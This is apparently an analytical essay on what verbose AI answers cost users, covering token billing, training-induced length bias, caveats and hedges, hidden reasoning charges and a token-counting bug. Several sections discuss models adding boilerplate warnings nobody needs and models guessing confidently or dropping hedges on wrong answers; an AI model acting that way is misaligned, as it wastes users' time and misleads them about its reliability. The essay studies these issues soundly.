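Alavi and colleagues estimate that impolite questions could earn OpenAI up to $11 million a month. They multiply 14 extra tokens per request by a price of $12 per million tokens and by 2.2 billion requests a day, which gives about $369,000 a day. This estimate is the difference between every request being impolite and every request being polite. In their data, 20.8% of the original questions were already polite. Counting only the impolite ones reduces the estimate to about $8.8 million a month, and also using the unadjusted difference of 12.4 tokens reduces it further to about $7.8 million.

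The other assumptions are harder to check. The estimate applies one price to every request, although many customers use much cheaper models. At the $0.50 per million tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Luna, the original $11 million would be about $460,000. The estimate also assumes every request is like a question typed into a chat window. Software sends many requests, often with fixed wording and a fixed answer format, so politeness may make no difference. The $11 million is revenue, and OpenAI would have to pay for the extra computing out of it.

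The saving is tiny for a single customer. If GPT-6 Astra responded to politeness in the same way, polite wording would save about $600 per million answers, after the cost of the extra input. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a model's training can affect a bill in ways the customer, and probably the provider, didn't intend. It provides no evidence that OpenAI deliberately made the model wordier with impolite users.

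### Training or billing?

If length comes mainly from training, it should appear even where nobody profits from it. If it comes from billing by the token, it should follow the money. The two explanations make different predictions in at least four cases:

| Case | Training explanation | Billing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | Long answers, because developers use similar methods | Shorter answers, because the developer earns nothing when others run the model |
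| Free chat services | Long answers | Short answers, because every token costs the company money |
| Successive versions of a model | Length rises or falls as training changes | Length stays high or grows while customers pay by the token |
| Cheap and expensive models from one company | No fixed pattern | Longest answers where each token earns most |

Many open-weight models are wordy. In the YapBench results, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote 313 extra characters and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote 725. Some developers of open-weight models also sell access by the token, which weakens the evidence that models become wordy without a profit motive. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3.1 32B Think, which wrote 531 extra characters, is a better case because the institute is a non-profit. But the institute used answers and judgements from GPT models in its training data for the Olmo 3 family. If a company had made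 its own models wordy for profit, other developers' models could have picked up the habit from such data, even if those developers didn't share the motive.

OpenAI described ChatGPT as too verbose when it launched, even though the service was free and every unnecessary token lost the company money. Billing is therefore hard to use as an explanation for the long answers. A company might accept long answers because they impress new users, but that would be a different commercial motive.

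The excess also rose and fell across OpenAI's main models, although the company charged developers by the token throughout. It was 51 characters for GPT-4, 253 for GPT-4 Turbo, 167 for GPT-4o, 168 for GPT-4.1, 101 for GPT-5, 112 for GPT-5.1 and 87 for GPT-5.2. If OpenAI had lengthened answers to earn more, it would have had little reason to cut the excess by two thirds between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2. These figures are stronger evidence against the billing explanation than for the training explanation, which is compatible with almost any pattern here.

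Prices within a company give a mixed result. These are the YapBench scores for four families of models, without extra reasoning where the researchers tested both settings:

| Family | Most expensive | Middle | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Opus: 97 | Sonnet: 285 | Haiku: 333 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5: 101 | Mini: 251 | Nano: 175 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1: 168 | Mini: 76 | Nano: 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Pro: 540 | Flash: 211 | Flash-Lite: 476 |

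The most expensive model is the least wordy in two of the four families and the wordiest in the other two. We wouldn't expect this split if billing drove length, but four families are too few to rule out a small effect.

Experiments are better evidence than rankings because researchers can change one thing at a time. Singhal and colleagues more than doubled the length of a model's answers through ordinary preference training, without billing any customers. The Allen Institute shortened its model's answers by changing the training data. Training alone is therefore enough to explain long answers. A company could still be lengthening answers deliberately as well, but detecting that would take the kind of tests described in the previous section.

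### The motive to fix it

Pricing can still matter if it affects how hard a company works to remove length bias. Correcting the bias takes research time and can lower test scores or, as Lamparth and colleagues found, accuracy. A provider that charges by the token would also sell fewer tokens once its answers got shorter.

In the earlier example, an answer needs 300 tokens but has 450, and the provider charges $50 per million tokens that cost $10 to serve. If a correction that cost $1 million to develop removed the extra 150 tokens from a billion answers, a provider selling flat subscriptions would save $1.5 million in computing and come out $500,000 ahead. A provider charging by the token would give up $6 million in profit as well as the $1 million, unless the shorter answers won or kept enough business to make up for it. Answers could therefore stay long without anyone deciding to pad them,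 because the correction could lose out each year to projects that bring in money.

None of the studies above tests whether metered providers are slower to correct length bias, and some evidence suggests they are not. OpenAI's answers became shorter while it charged by the token, and the developers of MiMo and DeepSeek built length penalties into their training. Test scores may matter more than billing, because when judges prefer long answers, even a company that sells only subscriptions scores worse if it shortens its answers.

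Developers also pay for long answers when they train a model. In one of the main training runs for Olmo 3's reasoning models, each step took about 1,000 seconds, of which 125 were spent updating the model and the rest waiting for it to finish writing its answers.

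## What caveats and hedges cost, and what they are worth

Caveats make answers longer, but some of them save the reader from a mistake. A customer who pays by the token pays the same rate for useful and useless caveats.

### Three kinds of caveat

Suppose a user in the United States asks a model how to get old paint off a wooden window frame. The model answers, "Sand it with 80-grit paper, then smooth the wood with 120-grit." It could then add any of these sentences:

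| Kind | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Hedge | That should work for one or two coats, but I can't tell how thick yours is, and thick paint may clog the paper. |
| Warning | If your house dates from before 1978, test the paint for lead first, because sanding lead paint fills the room with poisonous dust. |
| Boilerplate caveat | Home improvement projects can carry risks, so always follow the manufacturer's safety instructions and consider consulting a qualified professional before you begin work. |

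The hedge shows the user where missing information might make the advice fail. The warning changes what the user should do, because many houses built before the US banned lead in household paint in 1978 still have some. The boilerplate caveat would fit almost any question about a house and gives this user nothing to act on.

Each sentence has 23 words, or about 31 tokens. At $50 per million tokens, each costs about $0.0015.

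The same sentence can be useful to one person and boilerplate to another. A warning about lead is pointless if the user has already said that the house dates from 2010. "Consult a qualified professional" is good advice for someone who wants to replace a fuse box and doesn't know how to turn off the power. So a filter that looks only for certain phrases will remove some useful caveats and leave some pointless ones in place.

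### What a caveat costs to read

Longer caveats are often a short paragraph. A caveat of 90 tokens, or about 68 words, costs $0.0045 at $50 per million tokens. Reading it takes about 17 seconds, and that time is worth roughly 14 cents at the $30 an hour used earlier. On a cheaper model, the tokens cost less but the caveat takes just as long to read.

The caveat has little financial effect on the provider under any of the usual pricing schemes. If serving costs $10 per million tokens, a metered provider earns $0.0036 from the caveat and a flat-rate provider loses $0.0009. Both amounts are less than 3% of what the reader loses.

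A warning that takes 17 seconds to read and might prevent a $1,000 mistake is worth the reading time if it changes the decision of even one reader in 7,000. On this reasoning, a model should include a great many warnings.

But people stop reading warnings that rarely apply to them, and this is probably the larger cost. Suppose 20 answers in every 1,000 need a warning. If the model adds one only to those, a user might read 90% of them, or 18. If it adds one to every answer, the user might start skipping them and read only 20%, including 4 of the useful ones. These percentages are invented to illustrate how the costs compare. The 980 needless caveats add $4.41 to a metered bill. If each of the 14 missed warnings had a one in 100 chance of preventing a $1,000 mistake, missing them costs the user $140 on average, which no pricing scheme includes in the bill.

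### Do models pad when they are unsure?

Some padding may be a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this "verbosity compensation" and compare it to the way people hesitate when they are unsure. They measured it like this:

1. They took 2,359 questions from five datasets and kept only questions whose correct answer was one to three words long. Most were about a long text, such as a research paper, a book or a film script.
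2. They told 14 models to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could.
3. They counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose.
4. They scored each answer by how much of the correct answer it contained.

This scoring favours long answers, because extra words give a model more chances to include the right ones. Verbose answers still scored about 12 points lower than concise ones on average across all models and datasets. The gap was widest for questions about research papers, where concise answers scored 62.8 on average and verbose ones 42.4. Verbose answers scored higher in about one in ten combinations of model and dataset.

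GPT-4o gave verbose answers to 29% of the questions on average, while Llama 3 70B, the most concise model, did so for about 14%. Some of these answers were vague. When asked for the size of a dataset, a model replied "It is very large" instead of 3,029. Others listed several possibilities, such as "Pig, donkey, rabbit" in reply to a question about bunny costumes.

Zhang and colleagues then estimated the uncertainty of four of the models. For three open models they used perplexity, which measures how improbable the words in an answer were under the model's own probabilities. For the fourth, a closed model, they compared several answers to the same question. In all four models, uncertainty was higher for longer answers, and it rose sharply at around three tokens.

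They suggest that this happens because of how a model picks each token from candidates with different probabilities. If the model has learned that the answer is 16.5, "16" stands out. If it hasn't learned the answer, no informative token stands out, so it picks a safe opening, such as a phrase from the question. That opening can't end a sentence, so the model has to keep writing.

The experiment doesn't show that the extra words cause errors. Hard questions could produce answers that are both long and wrong, and shortening those answers wouldn't correct them. The three-token limit is also crude, since a correct answer of three words can take more than three tokens. In a smaller test, two of the models reasoned in steps and were told to keep each step under ten tokens. Answers that broke this limit in any step scored 11 to 25 points lower, so the pattern isn't limited to answers of a few words.

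Length can still help decide when to use a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues sent a question to one whenever the weaker model gave a verbose answer. On the research papers, Mistral 7B alone was verbose 63.8% of the time and GPT-4o alone 31.8%. Using GPT-4o only when Mistral's answer was verbose lowered the rate to 16.6%.

The study appeared at a workshop in November 2025 as *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models*, but all 14 models in it date from 2024 or earlier. The YapBench results described earlier cover newer models but measure only length, so they don't show whether the wordier answers were less accurate.

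*Only Say What You Know* (2026), a newer study of longer factual answers, found the opposite relationship between doubt and length. Its method judges how reliable each step of the model's reasoning is before the model writes its answer. The researchers switched some of these judgements at random. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made the answers substantially longer, and marking reliable steps as unreliable made them shorter.

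The two results are compatible. A model that must supply a single fact it doesn't know may pad its answer. A model writing a longer answer can choose which facts to include, and an overconfident one includes more. The extra text is a bad sign in both cases, but in the second it looks like thoroughness rather than hesitation.

### How much a hedge tells the reader

Hedges are useful only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested this in November and found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedged answer was wrong 64.0% of the time, and an unhedged one 40.2%. These rates imply that about 44% of all the answers were wrong, so the questions must have been difficult for the models. In 1,000 such answers, the numbers would look roughly like this:

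| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 110 | 62 | 172 |
| Not hedged | 334 | 494 | 828 |
| Total | 444 | 556 | 1,000 |

A reader who checked only the 172 hedged answers would find 110 errors, compared with about 76 if they checked 172 answers at random. The hedges therefore help, but a reader who relied on them would miss three quarters of the errors.

The value of a hedge can be put as a ratio:

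*P*(hedge | wrong) / *P*(hedge | right) = 0.247 / 0.111 ≈ 2.2

When the reader sees a hedge, the odds that the answer is wrong rise by a factor of 2.2, from 0.8 to about 1.8. A caveat that appears on every answer is equally common on right and wrong ones, so its factor is 1 and the odds don't change. By this measure, adding hedges to more answers makes each hedge less informative unless the model adds them mostly to wrong answers.

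However, an honestly hedged answer will often be correct. If a model says it is 60% sure, it should be right 60% of the time, and readers shouldn't count those correct answers against the model.

Some of the most useful hedges were nearly absent. The test included questions with missing context, such as how old the president is without naming a country, so a model had to guess what the user meant in order to answer. The models' answers to these questions were wrong 52.0% of the time, and only 27 of 471 attempted answers first stated the assumption or mentioned the missing context. A hedge like "Assuming you mean France" takes only a few tokens and lets the user see immediately if the guess is wrong.

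### Pressures other than price

Companies have legal reasons to want caveats. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public guide to how its models should behave, listed protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" as one of its goals. That is a motive for adding warnings, but it doesn't show that any particular caveat came from the company's lawyers.

Liability gives providers a financial reason to add too many warnings. Adding the 90-token caveat to a million answers costs a flat-rate provider $900 in computing. If the caveat reduces the risk of a $1 million legal bill by a tenth of a percentage point, it saves the provider $1,000 on average. But if everyone reads it, readers spend about 4,700 hours doing so, worth about $142,000. A metered provider doesn't even bear the $900, because its customers pay for the tokens.

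Liability gives a company more reason to add generic warnings than to make a model admit what it doesn't know. A generic warning might satisfy the company's lawyers because it covers many situations at once. Admitting doubt about a particular fact protects the company less and makes the product look weaker.

According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who compare answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. Training can amplify this preference, as it does the preference for length, so a model could learn to add plenty of general information but express very little doubt.

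Tests of ability have a similar effect. Most score an answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists well-known tests that do this, including GPQA (graduate-level science) and SWE-bench (fixing software). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to students who guess in a hard exam because a blank answer gets no marks.

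For example, suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly:

| | Guesses | Admits it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 0 |
| Usual score | 70 | 60 |
| Score with one point off per wrong answer | 40 | 60 |

Under the usual scoring, the model that makes 30 errors looks better than the one that makes none. Taking off points for wrong answers can reverse this. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right raises the expected score only when

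*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should guess only when it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer loses three points, it should be more than 75% sure.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that developers should change the scoring of the tests that already dominate public rankings. They say separate tests for invented facts wouldn't be enough, because developers would still train their models to do well on the main ones. But a company that trained its model to admit ignorance before the scoring changed would fall in the rankings, so each company has a reason to wait for the others.

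Training seems to make models worse at judging their own reliability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% but also increased calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by 13.1%. Formatting the text as a conversation, as chat services do, added another 2.7%. No customer paid by the token in this experiment, so the overconfidence doesn't need a commercial explanation.

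### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI has asked its models to be open about doubt since at least 2024, when its first Model Spec included "Express uncertainty" in a list of default behaviours, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In the same list, OpenAI asked models to be "thorough but efficient", which shows that it saw the need to balance detail against length.

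In 2025, OpenAI ranked its instructions by authority. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* shows that "Express uncertainty" became a guideline, the weakest kind. Under the October 2025 version, context alone can override a guideline. For example, a model asked to talk like a realistic pirate can swear even if the user never mentioned swearing. By the same logic, a user who writes "just give me the number" might get an answer without a hedge, even though they never asked the model to hide its doubts. A rule against giving regulated advice, which plausibly covers medicine and law, had more authority, and users could not override it.

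OpenAI rewrote the document again on October 29, 2026. The current version puts honesty and transparency among five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules and now wants style to adapt to people's preferences. That could reduce boilerplate for people who dislike it, but a model that follows preferences too closely could drop useful hedges as well. OpenAI tries to prevent this in the document, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model is not supposed to tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

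The new version of the Model Spec is clearer about warnings that affect a decision. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out when appropriate, but it should leave the choice to the user. Such a reminder is useful when the email is angry but becomes boilerplate if the model attaches it to every email it drafts.

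Anthropic puts more weight on the model's own judgement. When it announced a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said it wanted the model to meet "high standards of honesty" and to handle real decisions with skill and nuance. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action.

A fixed rule such as "always add a warning to medical answers" is easy to check, but it adds a needless warning when someone asks how many bones are in the hand. A model that uses judgement can treat that question differently from one about an overdose, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when the model got it wrong. In practice the two companies' approaches overlap, because OpenAI also tells its models to consider context and Anthropic also gives Claude specific guidelines.

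Neither document guarantees what a user will see. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI admits that they don't fully meet it yet. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) published tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow the Spec. Such tests could show whether a new model has become less likely to disclose its uncertainty, provided they include questions the model can't answer.

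### What disappears when answers get shorter

There are two ways to shorten an uncertain answer. Suppose a model writes, "The bridge opened in 1932, probably in March, and I think it cost about £4 million, but I'm not sure of the figure." It could drop the claims it doubts:

"The bridge opened in 1932."

Or it could keep the claims and drop the doubt:

"The bridge opened in March 1932 and cost £4 million."

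Both versions are much shorter than the original, but the first is more reliable and less likely to mislead. On price alone, a metered customer would slightly prefer the first, because it is the shortest. But a rater who likes detailed, confident answers would probably choose the second, which would probably also score higher on a test that gave credit for the month and the cost without penalising errors. Pressure to shorten answers, combined with this kind of rating and scoring, could therefore remove the hedges and keep the guesses.

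Something like this happened in the length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues described earlier, where the model became more confident but less accurate on open factual questions.

Shorter answers can also be more accurate. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to tempt a model into repeating common misconceptions. With a standard prompt, the answers averaged 554 characters and scored 61% on the first 200 questions. With a prompt for brief reasoning and a 64-token limit, the average fell to 245 characters and the score rose to 75%.

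This result shows that an answer can lose more than half its length and improve, if the model uses the remaining words to work out what is true. It doesn't show that shortening alone makes an answer more accurate, because the researchers asked for reasoning as well as brevity. On the first 100 questions, ordinary step-by-step reasoning gave the same gain of 14 points over the standard prompt, but those answers averaged 1,144 characters. Much of that length may have been unnecessary, although the two gains come from different numbers of questions.

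How the model used its words mattered more than how many it used. In the same study, telling the model to act as a fact-checker and examine common beliefs raised its score on all 817 questions to 80.2%, about 19 points above the standard prompt. The researchers left this result out of their main comparison because the instruction matches what TruthfulQA tests and might help less elsewhere.

The experiments suggest that a developer can make answers shorter without making them less accurate or less honest, but can't tell from token counts whether this has happened. The developer could instead ask the model the same questions before and after the change, and measure how often it hedges wrong answers and right answers each time. If both rates fall by half, their ratio stays at 2.2, but only 55 of the 444 wrong answers in the table above are hedged, instead of 110.

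The savings from cutting hedges are tiny by comparison. If each of the 172 hedges in the table were 31 tokens long, like the one about the window frame, removing them all would save a metered customer 27 cents per thousand answers. It would also remove the only visible sign of doubt from 110 wrong answers.

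## Paying for reasoning that users cannot see

When a model reasons before it answers, the customer also pays for the reasoning, which the provider usually hides. The reasoning is often many times longer than the answer, so visible hedges and caveats make up only a small part of the bill.

### How reasoning gets onto the bill

Reasoning is ordinary text. The blog post *what is reasoning* explains that a reasoning model learns in training to write its working on a scratchpad before its final answer, and that software then sends the scratchpad to a separate stream. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model first works through a series of divisions, starting with 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, and then answers 21.

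Anthropic never shows customers the original reasoning. Its API returns either a summary written by a different model or, by default on its newer models, an empty field. The customer pays for the full reasoning in both cases, so the token count on the bill doesn't match the text in the reply. Anthropic says it provides summaries to prevent misuse, which presumably includes copying the reasoning to train a rival model. According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI also offers customers only a summary. By contrast, Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, returns the full reasoning as visible text.

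Anthropic and OpenAI both charge for reasoning at the output price. Google does the same, according to a reply in the forum thread *Are the thinking tokens counted in the output price for 2.5 Flash?* In an example from the OpenAI forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a model uses 3,000 reasoning tokens and writes a 300-token answer, so the customer pays for about 3,300 output tokens. At $40 per million output tokens, the price of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the customer would pay 13.2 cents, including 1.2 cents for the visible answer.

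Customers can also pay for reasoning and get no answer. A developer can limit how many tokens a model generates, but the model may reach the limit while still reasoning. OpenAI then charges for the input and the reasoning, though the reply is empty. It advises developers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens when they start using reasoning models, which would cost $1.00 on GPT-6.2 Astra if the model used them all.

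Switching reasoning off is no longer possible on either company's best public model, although both models reason less about simple requests.

### What the extra tokens buy

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, analysed 151 test runs by 27 versions of models on seven tests, including maths, coding and science. They took most of the token counts and scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each reasoning model, they calculated how much of the cost went on reasoning:

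reasoning cost share = cost of reasoning tokens / total cost of input, reasoning and answer

The median share was 94.7%, and for several leading models it was above 99%. These figures come from tests where the final answer is often a single letter or number. The share was lower on tests that needed longer answers, so it would probably also be lower when a user asks for a report.

To judge whether reasoning was worth the cost, Wani and colleagues divided the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, by the ratio of tokens generated with reasoning to tokens generated without it. If reasoning raises accuracy by five points and uses five times as many tokens, the score is 1, which they treat as the break-even point. That threshold is a convention, since one more correct answer in 100 is worth more to a hospital than to someone writing a quiz. Competition maths, where each step depends on the one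 before, had the highest average score. Tests of knowledge scored much lower, because thinking for longer can't reliably recover a fact the model doesn't know.

Making a model reason for longer often improved its accuracy very little. On the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, reasoning rose from 76.7% to 85.5% of GPT-5.5's cost between its "high" setting and the next one up. If the input and the visible answer cost the same at both settings, the total bill rose by about 60%. Accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points, which is less than one question. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 1.7 points lower on the same test at its maximum setting, but that is a difference of only three or four questions and could be chance.

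The researchers work for Lenovo, which sells servers. They also found that running open models on one's own hardware could be 2 to 26 times cheaper than renting them, assuming the hardware is kept busy. Lenovo's commercial interest matters more for that comparison than for the reasoning shares, which come from published prices and mostly from another firm's data.

Some of the reasoning may be wasted. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) examined where a small open model wrote "Wait" in one chain of reasoning. Early on, the model used the word to introduce useful corrections. Later, it used the word to return to a step it had already confirmed, using about 700 tokens. The researchers also trained several models to cut passages in which the model had low confidence. Qwen-8B's average output on four maths tests fell from 6,252 tokens to 1,476,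 while its accuracy went from 61.9% to 62.7%.

The comparison probably makes the shorter version look better than it should, because a limit of 8,192 tokens would have cut off some of the original model's longest attempts. Still, at $40 per million tokens, the average cost would have fallen from 25 cents to 6 cents. A customer who saw only the final answers could not have known how little the other 19 cents bought.

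### Caveats on a reasoning bill

Suppose the 300-token answer above includes a 90-token boilerplate caveat. The caveat costs 0.36 cents, or 2.7% of the 13.2-cent total. A 31-token hedge, like the one about the window frame, would account for 0.9%. The customer would save as much by cutting the reasoning by 3% as by removing the caveat.

At the median share Wani and colleagues found, the input and answer together make up 5.3% of the cost, so a caveat that filled a third of the answer would account for less than 2% of the bill.

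The main reason to remove boilerplate is still the reader's time, worth about 14 cents by the earlier estimate.

### Price per token and cost per task

Because models use such different amounts of reasoning, the model with the lowest price per token may not be the cheapest to use. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, tested eight models on requests to use outside software, such as placing a stock order. They measured what they call chattiness:

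chattiness = actual cost per request / cost if the model had written the average number of output tokens

The average covers all eight models. A score above 1 means a model costs more than its price list suggests. GPT-5.3-chat had the lowest score, 0.81, and wrote only 71 output tokens per request on average. Kimi-K2.5 had the highest, 1.20, followed by GPT-5-nano at 1.18. The researchers attribute GPT-5-nano's score to its hidden reasoning.

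Even so, GPT-5-nano was cheaper to use than Qwen-3.5-9B, which has a lower list price:

| | Qwen-3.5-9B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Input price per million tokens | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Output price per million tokens | $0.15 | $0.40 |
| Actual cost per million requests | $350 | $290 |
| Correct answers | 64.9% | 67.8% |

Before rounding, Qwen cost 23% more than GPT-5-nano, a reversal that seems to come mainly from the input. Agarwal and colleagues attribute it to the number of tokens Qwen used, and Qwen did write the most output, 299 tokens on average, but they also report that input made up 86% of its cost. That input cost about $300 per million requests, more than GPT-5-nano's total cost, although the two models have the same input price. Qwen may have split the same text into more tokens, or OpenAI may have discounted text it had already processed.

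An example with invented numbers shows how output alone can reverse the order. Two models receive the same 10,000 input tokens, and model A charges half as much per token as model B:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Input price per million tokens | $1 | $2 |
| Output price per million tokens | $10 | $20 |
| Output tokens, mostly reasoning | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| Actual cost | 10 cents | 8 cents |
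| Cost at the average of 6,000 output tokens | 7 cents | 14 cents |
| Chattiness | 1.43 | 0.57 |

Model A costs 25% more per attempt despite its lower prices. If A succeeds on 50% of attempts and model B on 80%, a customer who retries until the task is done pays an average of 20 cents with A and 10 cents with B.

Token counts alone can mislead too. Kokubu (2026), in *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring*, had four leading models of spring 2026 score the environmental reporting of ten Japanese companies. These are the averages per company:

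| Model | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 440 (estimated) | $0.054 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 528 | $0.089 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 832, plus 439 for reasoning | $0.849 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2,329 | $0.008 |

DeepSeek wrote more than four times as much as Claude and cost less than a tenth as much, because its tokens are so cheap.

Kokubu's figure of 85 cents per company for GPT-5.5 looks wrong, because the recorded tokens would cost about 7 cents at list price. Kokubu concludes that GPT-5.5 cost 5.6 times as much as the other three models together, but at 7 cents it would have cost less than half as much as they did. GPT-5.5's reasoning made little visible difference to the scores, since it gave the same score as another model in 64% of comparisons and never differed by more than two points out of five. But the study had no set of correct scores, so it can't show which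 model was right when they disagreed.

### When the same text has more tokens

The software that splits text into tokens is called a tokenizer. If a company releases a model with a new tokenizer that produces 20% more tokens from the same text, and the price per token stays the same, customers pay 20% more for that text. The company might have a good technical reason for the change, but anyone who looked only at the price list would miss the increase.

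Tokenizers can differ by more than that. In Kokubu's study, the same prompt averaged 9,033 input tokens per company on Claude Opus 4.7 and 6,571 on GPT-5.5. If both models charged $5 per million tokens, the input would cost 4.5 cents on Claude and 3.3 cents on GPT-5.5. This compares models from two developers, so it doesn't show that either developer's newer models count more tokens than its older ones.

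Customers can check how a new tokenizer changes input token counts by sending the same documents to the old and new models and comparing the counts. The tokenizer also changes the number of hidden reasoning tokens, but that is harder to check because customers don't have the reasoning text to recount.

### When the count is wrong

In July 2026 a developer who runs chess games between language models found that OpenAI had recorded 466,818 output tokens for a single move by GPT-5.6 Terra. The visible answer was "d1d4", and the same record listed only 21,064 reasoning tokens. In the forum thread *Gpt-5.6* (Ben_B, 2026), the developer and another user worked out what seemed to be happening:

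1. The model reasons in chunks of about 512 tokens.
2. After each chunk, the counter adds all the reasoning so far, instead of only the new chunk.
3. At the end, the counter adds the correct total as well.

With three chunks of 500 tokens, the correct count is 1,500. The faulty counter adds the running totals of 500, 1,000 and 1,500, then another 1,500, and reaches 4,500. In one test with 3,624 reasoning tokens in seven chunks and a four-token answer, the formula gave 18,124 tokens, the same number OpenAI reported. For long reasoning, doubling the length makes the overcharge almost four times as large.

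Ben_B calculated that about $320 of charges over two days should have been about $36. In *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, another customer reported paying $250 for one maths question. OpenAI had charged for 16 million output tokens, although the reasoning stopped at the limit of 128,000. The formula fits this case too, since it turns 250 chunks of 512 tokens into a count of about 16 million. OpenAI's staff passed Ben_B's case to a specialist team. In late August, the customer with the $250 charge was still asking for a refund.

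This looks like a mistake rather than fraud. Someone trying to cheat customers would be unlikely to report more tokens than the request allowed and also include a much smaller reasoning count that contradicted the total. Mistakes can also favour customers. OpenAI undercounted most users' use of GPT-6.2 in its launch week and did not charge them for the difference, according to The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026).

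But the chess developer caught the error partly because it was so large. Timing gave a further check that didn't depend on OpenAI's counts. Writing 466,818 tokens in that time would have required a speed of about 2,000 tokens per second, while the reasoning counts implied normal speeds of 60 to 92. If a provider inflated both counts by 20%, the implied speed would often stay within that normal range, and timing wouldn't reveal the error.

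Some customers don't even see how many reasoning tokens were used. In *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, a user of Google's model found a usage record that listed 1,107 input tokens and 1,193 visible output tokens, but a total of 4,598. The user believed the missing 2,298 were reasoning tokens that an outdated software development kit didn't list.

### Does competition reach the hidden tokens?

A provider that charges by the token earns as much from an extra reasoning token as from an extra visible one, but the customer can't read the hidden reasoning to check whether it was needed. This makes it easier for the provider to pad a bill with hidden reasoning than with visible text, and easier to leave waste uncorrected.

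Comparing providers on sample tasks still gives customers some protection, because they can measure the cost of each completed task without seeing the reasoning. They don't need to know whether a high cost came from padding, a new tokenizer or repetitive reasoning.

Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that customers had become much more interested in price and that newer reasoning models were using far more tokens on long tasks. OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80% and that of the middle one by 20%, but left the price of the most powerful one unchanged. This fits the earlier argument that competition restrains a provider least where its model has few rivals.

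OpenAI also advertises how few tokens its models need. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol came close to Claude Mythos Preview on a hacking test while using about a third as many output tokens, and an employee told users that the GPT-6.2 models give better results with fewer output tokens than their predecessors. A company trying to profit from padding probably wouldn't draw attention to token counts, though OpenAI chose which comparisons to publish.

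Using fewer tokens doesn't guarantee a lower bill. OpenAI charged twice as much per token for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4. *GPT-5.5 API Costs Doubled, But Real Bills Are Up 49-92%* describes how costs changed for customers who switched, as tracked by OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many providers' models. GPT-5.5 wrote shorter responses, so these customers' costs rose by less than the price per token did, but they still rose by at least 49%.

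## Subscriptions and message limits

On a flat subscription, extra reasoning and longer answers cost the provider money and bring in no additional revenue. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 600 messages, and the model uses 3,000 reasoning tokens and 300 visible tokens on each reply. At the serving cost of $10 per million tokens used earlier, the visible answers cost $1.80 a month and the reasoning costs $18, which leaves the provider 20 cents before input costs.

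If every answer grew to 450 tokens, the provider would spend another 90 cents and lose money on this subscriber. Cutting the reasoning by a third would save it $6. A flat fee therefore gives a provider some reason to remove padding and a much stronger reason to cut reasoning, which the subscriber can't see. The provider can also save money by switching to a cheaper model or limiting each subscriber's use.

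Usage limits shift some of the burden of waste back to the user. A subscriber who never reaches the limit loses only reading time to a long answer, but one who regularly reaches it has less use left for useful work. How much of the limit a refusal or a long answer wastes depends on what the company counts toward it.

### Limits counted in messages

In June 2026, ChatGPT Plus and Go subscribers could send up to 160 messages every three hours with GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. After that, ChatGPT switched them to a smaller version of the model until the limit reset. Go subscribers who turned on Thinking, a slower mode with more reasoning, got 10 messages every five hours.

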